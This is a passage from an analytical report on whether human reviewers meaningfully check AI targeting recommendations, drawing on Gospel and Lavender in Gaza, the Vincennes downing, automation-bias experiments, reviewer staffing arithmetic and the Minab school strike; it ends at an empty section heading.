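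The officer needs the information that the legal judgement depends on. For the warehouse, this means what is inside now, who uses the building and who lives next door. A confidence score of 92 per cent is a poor substitute because it measures how closely the warehouse resembles earlier examples.

An officer needs enough time to act on a doubt. Opening the target folder may take a minute, but another drone flight takes much longer, and an officer who cannot wait for the result has little reason to request the flight.

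Competence means knowing both the subject and the tool. An officer who knows that local farmers store grain in sheds of this type will question the entry, and so will one who knows that the detection model does badly in snow.

The officer also needs the authority to refuse, without having to justify each refusal to an impatient superior. A daily quota of approved targets weakens this authority even if every reviewer has a formal veto.

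Finally, the officer needs a source of information besides the tool, such as a report from someone who saw the rockets last night. Checking the warehouse against a map on which the same software has already marked it as hostile adds no new evidence.

A headquarters cannot easily make up for one missing condition by strengthening another. Five hours of study will not help if everything the officer reads comes from the same model, and even a perfect source will not help an officer who is not allowed to reject the recommendation.

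Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that when AI compresses the steps before a strike, it becomes hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised discernment. A log with 1,000 approvals and two refusals could result from an excellent tool or from reviewers who read nothing. To tell which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the approved targets from the beginning.

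### Designing for refusal

Software can make it easier or harder to meet these conditions. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase "human in the loop" too thin and propose four properties that a system should have:

- **Contestability:** authorised staff can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. If an officer strikes the warehouse off the list, the rest of the strike plan survives.
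- **Traceability:** staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output.
- **Escalation:** ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
- **Non-self-execution:** an output cannot directly trigger an attack.

Wei and Shu mainly address a state's dependence on commercial suppliers. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on real users. The proposals are still useful because a buyer can write them into a contract. Contestability may matter most in daily work, because a tired officer will be reluctant to reject one entry if that means rebuilding a plan for forty aircraft at three in the morning.

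Traceability is harder to achieve than it sounds. Chapa told the hearing that small changes in input can greatly change a statistical system's output, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. A log can show which version of a model was used and that its inputs were eleven intercepts and a satellite picture, but a reviewer may still not be able to tell why the model ranked the warehouse above the barracks.

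Escalation takes senior officers' time. If a tenth of 1,000 daily targets were ambiguous and each took half an hour to review, the higher level would have 50 hours of extra work a day. Non-self-execution is the easiest property to provide, and any system with a human in the loop already has it. None of the four properties gives the reviewer more time, more knowledge of the region or an independent source. These all depend on how the commander staffs and runs the headquarters.

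### What the tool leaves out

An officer may meet all five conditions for each entry on a list and still have no influence over what is on the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways made this point about the options a commander sees. Villar adds the legal objection that a learning system selects the features that best predict its labels, which need not be the facts that matter in law. A civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection only while taking part, so a reviewer has to know what the person did and when. A profile assembled from contacts and phone habits doesn't contain that information. Villar accepts tools that merely display information and objects to those that generate target profiles by themselves.

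As the Israeli military points out, the law also permits attacks on members of an organised armed group, whether or not they are fighting at that moment. The relevant fact is then membership, but a profile is weak evidence of that too, because a fighter's civilian cousin may have the same contacts.

Defenders of the tools can reply that human staffs have always narrowed the choice. Analysts discarded most of the raw intelligence, other officers ranked what was left, and the commander saw only a short list with a page or so on each target. Those officers were sometimes tired or prejudiced, and few could work as well at the end of a night shift as at the start. In remarks quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, argues that the first and the 200th targets from Gospel are of essentially the same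 quality.

The reply shows that narrowing is not a sufficient objection, but it leaves out two differences between analysts and models. A commander can ask an analyst why a building dropped off the list and what would put it back. Analysts also make different mistakes from one another, and colleagues will catch some of them. A single model repeats the same mistake in every similar case, so its consistency is an advantage only if the quality of its output is good.

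The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that supports Israel's use of the technology, described a related problem in its after-action report. Israel's system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. The software might have learned from those rejections. A headquarters can reduce the problem by keeping records of what analysts reject and by regularly having them examine places that the tool ranked low.

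### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, is the hardest test of these ideas. Most public information about the Israeli military's use of AI decision support in the war comes from anonymous soldiers and from officers' talks and writings, and the military disputes important parts of it.

Gospel runs on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms, according to a *Washington Post* investigation of December 2024 reprinted by the NZ Herald. It searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on press reports, lists family homes of suspected militants among Gospel's categories, along with "power targets", which are civilian structures attacked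 to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. A reviewer could correctly confirm that a building was a power target without learning anything that made the attack lawful.

Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In February 2023 an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a closely related one. The tool uses positive unlabelled learning. Its developers start with people whom the military already suspects and treat everyone else as unlabelled. The algorithm looks for characteristics that the suspects share, then searches for them in the rest of the population. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequent changes of phone or address. People who have fled their homes in a war also change phones and addresses, so these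 changes probably become a less reliable sign of militancy just as the military begins to use them heavily.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. In the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure that it was male. The military knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 men. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, and checking that the target was male would not have caught these errors.

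The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It says that the "system" is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also compared the tool to a glorified Excel sheet.

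The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's talk, which described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The second part may well describe the rules accurately, while the anonymous sources describe what some soldiers did. *The Washington Post* also found that vetting times varied more than the figure of 20 seconds suggests, and could range from three minutes to five hours. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used the tools more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

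The *Post*'s evidence suggests that several of the five conditions were missing at least some of the time. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists, although an internal audit found that some language software misunderstood important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not tell which they meant. Analysts had also lost some of their freedom to take a warning straight to senior commanders.

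The military also relaxed its rule on independent sources. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two supporting pieces of intelligence from humans. When the war began, the military reduced this to one, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any such intelligence. Some units used facial recognition to match people in their homes with stored pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but they only confirmed that the soldiers had found the man on the list. Some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether he was still an active member of Hamas.

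Commanders made these choices, and Human Rights Watch reports that officers also set the score at which a person became a possible target. Suppose, hypothetically, that a threshold of 90 produces 10,000 names, of which 5 per cent, or 500, are wrong. Lowering it to 80 doubles the list to 20,000 and raises the error rate to 10 per cent, or 2,000 people. The 10,000 added names therefore contain 1,500 mistakes, a rate of 15 per cent, which the average conceals. If reviewers approve nearly everything they see, the officer who lowers the threshold has more influence over who dies than any reviewer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly attributes Lavender's effect to a combination of the error rate, loose definitions of a target and links between military systems. It also finds that the option of deferring to the software left little room to contest its output.

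### When proportionality becomes a number

A reviewer who is satisfied that a target is military still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. According to the *Post*, Israeli software estimated how many civilians were in an area from drone footage and from phones in contact with cell towers. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, says commanders accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member and far more for senior ones. *The New York Times* put the figure at 20. Mimran says that in 2014 the accepted number was one civilian for a high-level militant.

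When software forecasts civilian deaths and a fixed limit applies, the decision can become a comparison of two numbers. If the forecast is 12 deaths and the limit is 15, the strike goes ahead. But the legal test is whether 12 deaths are excessive for the concrete advantage of this particular attack. A fixed limit permits the same number of deaths for a cook as for a rocket engineer of the same rank, and nobody has to explain what killing the cook would achieve. Once the forecast is under the limit, staff also have less reason to look for a smaller bomb or a time when fewer civilians are nearby.

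The forecast may be wrong too. Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of an Israeli military website that seemed to belong to the system for monitoring civilian movements. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, although the organisation could not confirm how the military used them. Locating phones from cell towers is also imprecise, and Gaza had little electricity for charging them, so fewer signals from a street may mean that phones had run out of power rather than that residents had left.

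The IDF says that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, not by category, and refrains from strikes when the harm would be excessive. Commanders also need estimates, because they cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of how many people live near the target. The American threshold for civilian harm determines only who decides, and that person must still judge whether the harm is excessive. The threshold becomes dangerous when staff assume that any strike below it is lawful.

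### How many reviewers a headquarters needs

The number of staff needed for careful review is the number of targets multiplied by the hours spent on each, divided by the length of a shift. A thousand targets at 30 minutes each need 500 hours, or about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. Five thousand targets need 2,500 hours, or about 208 reviewers. The table shows the same calculation for the review times reported from Gaza.

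| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers for 1,000 a day | Reviewers for 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 4 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 | 208 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 417 | 2,083 |

Half an hour is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't allow for breaks or second opinions. If a lawyer also spends half an hour on each target, the total doubles. A headquarters can add analysts and lawyers, but it has one commander. A commander who personally approved 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, so at this pace more junior officers have to make many of the decisions.

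Even so, the number of reviewers needed is small for a large force. At half an hour per target, 14 people could review the American average in Iran of about 340 targets a day. Finding 14 people who know the region, the law and the software may be difficult, but they would cost very little compared with the aircraft and munitions.

The same holds for Lavender. Half an hour for each of 37,000 names comes to 18,500 hours, which 100 reviewers could finish in a little over 15 days. The *Post* reports that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock early in the war. Many had other work, and buildings needed vetting too, so the military might not have been able to spare 100. But a shortage of people does not fully explain 20-second checks. One of Abraham's sources said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that in such cases "you're willing to take the margin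 of error".

Vetting targets before a war moves most of the review hours into peacetime. Ten analysts working eight-hour days could give 1,000 targets half an hour each in less than seven days. Once fighting starts, the staff only has to check whether anything has changed. At five minutes per target, this takes 83 hours in total and requires seven reviewers instead of 42. A high number of strikes on the first day of a war therefore does not prove that the review was hasty.

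Israel had prepared in this way. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, created to build a bank of targets before any conflict. The *Post* adds that analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Mimran estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, which is 60 to 120 officer-days for each target, including finding it.

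The military used Gospel to refill its target bank in Gaza when it ran low. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year there and that the machine produced 100 a day. Four or five reviewers could spend half an hour on each of those 100 targets, whereas the older targets had received weeks of work. Analysts therefore had the least time to examine the targets with the least history behind them.

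## When people trust the machine too much or too little

An officer with enough time and an independent source of information still has to judge when to trust the software. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have checked it. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels the warehouse a rocket store, and the officer approves the strike without opening the drone video, which shows sacks of flour. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. If the map shows no protected site at an address, the officer may not think to ask whether the building is a clinic. Errors of omission matter most where records are out of date, as they were for the school at Minab.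 They are hard to find afterwards because the log contains no bad recommendation to review.

Calibrated reliance means following advice only as far as its accuracy in that kind of case warrants. The overall share of advice that someone follows is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an officer rejects 50. If the officer chose those 50 at random, 47 or 48 of the wrong ones would still get through on average. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

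The consequences of a mistake also depend on the advice. An officer may kill patients by wrongly rejecting advice that a building is a clinic, whereas wrongly rejecting advice that it is a rocket store may mean losing a military opportunity.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. Radar data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending, as an attacker might.

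*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the 1988 downing of an Iran Air flight as a case of harmful algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official record supports a narrower claim. In an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensor data was accurate, but that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew's screens showed the correct altitude, but Aegis had not identified the plane as civilian.

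Why they misread the altitude is still disputed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on the design. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare, in their heads or on scratch pads, readings taken at different times. An engineer at the manufacturer had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen a plane descending.

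The crew also believed a misleading signal. An operator picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced the aircraft as an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left the equipment's range setting on the airfield, so the signal may have come from another aircraft there. Within a few minutes, the crew had misread correct data and accepted data that did not belong to their target. The chairman doubted that the altitude report decided the outcome, since the captain had less than five minutes to decide about an aircraft flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. Failure to use correct data can contribute to a disaster, but there is little evidence that this crew distrusted their computer.

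The Patriot crews in the friendly-fire accidents of 2003 trusted their system too much. Three of the system's 12 engagements in Iraq involved friendly aircraft, and three allied airmen died. Ding traces these incidents largely to the way the system interpreted friend-or-foe signals, a weakness already seen in exercises. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that doctrine, training and procedure can themselves create automation bias. If a headquarters orders its staff to accept a tool's output, the order is at fault, and better individual judgement will not correct it.

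### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in May 2025 among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022. They drew the civilians from a nine-country survey of 9,000 adults, keeping only those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

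Each participant gave a first answer and then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answers. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

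Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could have checked the advice in those rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch on right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

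The first and last percentages for each group differ because they have different denominators. The first counts all trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make an error of commission, which were about half of the 516 cadet trials. The last comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Kahn and colleagues ran it on only the 870 trials, across both groups, in which the advice was wrong. Excluding the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. These higher rates are the ones to use to estimate how many of a tool's mistakes a reviewer would let through.

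If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers would miss about 4 of the errors if they performed like the cadets and about 9 if they performed like the civilians. At the American pace in Iran, a headquarters would reach 1,000 recommendations in three days. This calculation assumes that officers would catch errors in a real target folder as often as cadets caught them in pictures of aircraft.

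The figure of about 45 per cent for algorithm aversion is less reliable than it looks. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The number of trials suggests that they applied this test even when the person's first answer already matched the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials if none were excluded, close to the 516 reported. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the correct advice "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as averse. On that reading, cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and so must usually have agreed with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence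 in one's first answer. The measure therefore cannot establish that aversion is more common than automation bias.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. It is sensible to care about testing, but in this experiment the "well-tested" advice was wrong just as often as the rest. Officers who rely on such descriptions will be well calibrated only to the extent that the descriptions are accurate.

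It is also unclear what protected the cadets. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. The regression also adjusts for knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex, none of which predicted who followed wrong advice. This weakens the suggestion that West Point's AI teaching protected the cadets, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it did.

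The cadets were students aged 21 to 26, and none was a serving targeting officer. Their only stake was bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. ChatGPT was released during the three years between the two surveys, although Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. The design could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The adviser gave a one-word label, whereas a language model can supply a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

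### Other experiments with soldiers

The civilian data came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some staff worse at judging a tool. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey included few experts.

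In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a robot, and reported that they trusted the advice too much. The West Point figures, by contrast, come from rounds in which the answer was visible. A targeting officer may face either situation, depending on whether the target folder contains anything to check the advice against.

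The largest military study found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting tool and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but more detailed information closed this gap.

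These results challenge the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines, but they do not refute the accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Participants in an experiment know that they are being studied, and they do not have hundreds more names waiting. Comparing two sources also cannot show whether people examine either one properly. A soldier might approve 70 per cent of the machine's proposals and 80 per cent of the analysts' without checking any of them. Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

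Refusing a sound target is not always an error. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons. If software supplies fifty lawful targets a day and staff approve each one because it is correct, their reliance on the software may be perfectly calibrated while the destruction grows. An interface that increases approvals therefore does not necessarily improve decisions.

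Some soldiers appear to ignore the machine. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Australian officer trainees watched short films of a person approaching a patrol and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct labels of the kind computer vision produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. Among 54 trainees who watched clear footage, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers then darkened and blurred the films for another 27 trainees, expecting them to rely on the labels more, but again found no significant effect.

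In one set of clear films with wrong labels, the researchers estimate that trainees made the correct decision 94 per cent of the time when a person in uniform held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the person held an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions in that set, although there was room for improvement, and trainees remained confident even when they were wrong. But the second round had only 27 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* concludes that researchers should not assume that people give a tool's data any weight.

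In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at that college and the Naval War College to find out what would make them trust AI. He presented them with invented military systems that differed in nine respects, including precision, autonomy and civilian deaths, and asked them to rate their trust in each (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Average trust was only 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but use of the same technology by an adversary did not.

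These findings describe attitudes, which may differ from how an officer acts on a night shift. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned that officers may approve tools they do not trust. None of these researchers watched working analysts use their own tools on real cases, so the error rate in a targeting cell remains unknown.

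### Why a better tool can hide its mistakes

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. One reason is that people learn from experience to expect no errors. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer may check carefully all morning and find nothing, and will probably check less carefully in the afternoon. The remaining errors are also likely to be plausible ones, since developers tend to find and fix the obvious ones first.

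A less obvious reason applies even to a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose an officer judging alone is right in 85 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and the officer and the tool err independently. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases.

| Accuracy of the tool | Disagreements | Tool wrong | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 290 | 170 | 120 |
| 98% | 164 | 17 | 147 |

With the weaker tool, an officer who disagrees is usually right and should usually hold firm. With the better one, the officer is wrong in about nine disagreements out of ten, so giving way is sensible in any single case. But an officer who always gives way will catch none of the 17 catchable errors. The officer can avoid this problem only by getting new evidence, such as another drone flight, instead of choosing between the two existing opinions. A disagreement should therefore trigger a further check, at least when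 lives depend on the answer.

Making a tool more accurate can increase the number of mistakes that reach a commander. If a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers follow 8.3 per cent of its wrong advice, about 4 errors reach the commander. If an improved version makes only 10 errors but its reputation leads reviewers to follow half of them, 5 reach the commander. Testing the software without its users would show only the fivefold drop in errors.

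### Training, procedure and design

States are relying heavily on training. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls for enough training to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with training being helpful, but they do not show that it was, because cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their courses. CSET concludes that organisations can reduce the bias, but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. Ding is more doubtful and argues that even the best-trained crew could have struggled with the *Vincennes*'s displays in combat. Practice with the actual tool, including examples of its typical failures, seems more promising than general lessons about AI, although none of these studies compared the two.

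Another proposal is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Every participant in the West Point experiment did this, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helps. It may partly explain why so few cadets followed wrong advice. If so, error rates would be higher in a headquarters where analysts first see an image with a yellow box already drawn on it. Answering first may also make people keep a wrong answer when the advice is right. A headquarters could try the method on a sample of images with the boxes hidden, but not on every image, because analysts would then have to do all the searching that the software was supposed to do for them.

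Supervisors could also seed the queue with recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test baggage screeners in a similar way, with artificial images of weapons. There is little evidence on using this method for targeting, and none of the experiments described here tried it, but it would at least give a headquarters an error rate for its own reviewers instead of one measured on students. The sample must be large enough, because a team that catches all of 20 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The seeded errors must also resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the software must prevent anyone from sending one to a pilot.

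The evidence for interface design is somewhat stronger. In the Israeli experiments, showing more of the information behind a recommendation reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the warehouse case, a link to last night's drone video would help more than a paragraph explaining why the model is 92 per cent confident.

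A useful change to a display can be small. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Ding argues that such faults survive because users see the product too late. The Navy reviewed the written requirements for Aegis and then met the developers for only a few hours. The 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day rounds with its suppliers are a better model, provided someone measures whether each change helps users reject wrong advice as well as accept right advice.

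### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies depend on a reviewer who could do the job without the tool. *Deskilling* is the loss of that ability through lack of practice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgement. Analysts who spend two years confirming yellow boxes get little practice at searching an unmarked image. Their successors may never learn to do it, because the software has taken over the easy cases that beginners used to train on.

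Skill loss also makes the problem of disagreement worse. If the officer's unaided accuracy falls from 85 to 70 per cent while the tool stays at 98, the two disagree in 308 of 1,000 cases, and the tool is wrong in only 14 of them. The officer's doubts are now right about one time in 22 instead of one in ten, so the officer has even less reason to act on them. Both are wrong in another 6 cases, twice as many as before, and nobody notices.

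Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also discuss *moral deskilling*, the weakening of a person's ability to make ethical judgements. A commander who has always compared a forecast of civilian deaths with a fixed limit has had little practice at asking whether those deaths would be justified. Moral deskilling would be hard to detect, because judgements about proportionality can't be checked against known correct answers, as judgements about aircraft can.

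No one knows how quickly any of this happens in a headquarters. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian sessions about 20, so neither could show how years of use affect an analyst. Reliance may also fall over time. Lushenko cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined as users saw it make errors.

Some loss of skill is acceptable when a tool is good, as it is for navigators, who now seldom steer by the stars. Losing targeting skills is more serious, because an enemy will try to deceive or disable the software, and staff will need those skills most when the enemy succeeds. A headquarters could check whether its analysts are losing skill by giving each of them 50 unlabelled images a month and comparing the scores over time. At a minute per image, the test would take less than an hour.

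## How an outdated record can reach a target list

A skilled and careful analyst can approve the wrong target if everything on the screen comes from one old record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. US target data still described the building as part of a naval base, although a fence had separated the school from the base for about ten years. The campaign relied heavily on Maven, but it is unclear how much the software contributed to this mistake.

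### The age and origin of a record

*Data currency* is how recently someone checked a record against what it describes. The date of the last edit is a poor guide to it. Suppose the warehouse's database entry was last edited in January 2026, when a clerk corrected the spelling of the town's name. An analyst last confirmed the label "rocket store" in 2021, using a picture from 2018. The entry looks up to date, but the newest evidence for the label is eight years old.

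A record's *provenance* is the history of who created it, what evidence they used, and who has changed it since. Users need it to judge how current a record is and whether two records that agree are separate pieces of evidence. If the map label and the target folder both copy the same 2018 report, their agreement is not further evidence that the report is correct.

Some facts in a target record go out of date faster than others. A rocket launcher's position may be wrong within the hour. A building's coordinates stay right for decades, but its use can change in a week, so a database can hold a building's exact location but list the wrong use. If 1 per cent of the buildings in a target bank changed use each year and nobody checked them, about 96 entries in 1,000 would be wrong after ten years.

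### Three systems that can disagree

Three kinds of system may hold information about the same building. An authoritative database contains the official entry for each target, analysts keep notes in their own tools, and a planning platform such as Maven brings data together for the staff who plan strikes.

The authoritative American database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes it as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, oversees both. At least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to the authoritative one. The problem predates Maven's use in Iran. In Syria in the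 mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Suppose an analyst sees a playground in a new picture of a building recorded as a barracks and writes a note about it. If nothing transfers the note to the authoritative database, the official entry doesn't change, and the planning platform uses that entry to label the building "barracks" on today's map. No error message appears, because no software compares the note with the entry. The analyst may reasonably believe that the agency now knows about the playground, and a planner who sees the label may reasonably assume it reflects everything the agency knows.

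Some changes also take more than a correction to an existing entry. When a fence divides a base, someone has to create a new entry for the part outside the fence and remove that part from the old one. Until then, a building outside the fence can still be labelled "military" as part of a compound it no longer belongs to.

### From naval base to school

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in one compound, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. The legal analysis website Just Security adds that workers removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had an internet presence for years. This part of the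 account is secure because outsiders can examine the satellite pictures and web pages.

Unnamed officials are the main source for what happened inside the American system. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. The Decoder reports that the note never reached commanders and that nobody updated the entry after later reviews of the building. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complains in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

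Kaine's letter asks why the Pentagon ignored the analyst's concerns, which assumes that someone read them. A supervisor may have seen the note and made the mistake of dismissing it, or nobody may have seen it because the systems were not linked. The Decoder's account suggests the second explanation, but only the unpublished investigation could show which happened.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources described information from a decade ago. If the Times is right, the picture dated from about 2019, when the fence had already stood for at least two years. Reviewers could therefore have seen the change even in the old picture, and one analyst did notice it that year. A newer picture would have made the change more obvious. One from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

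### The last weeks before the strike

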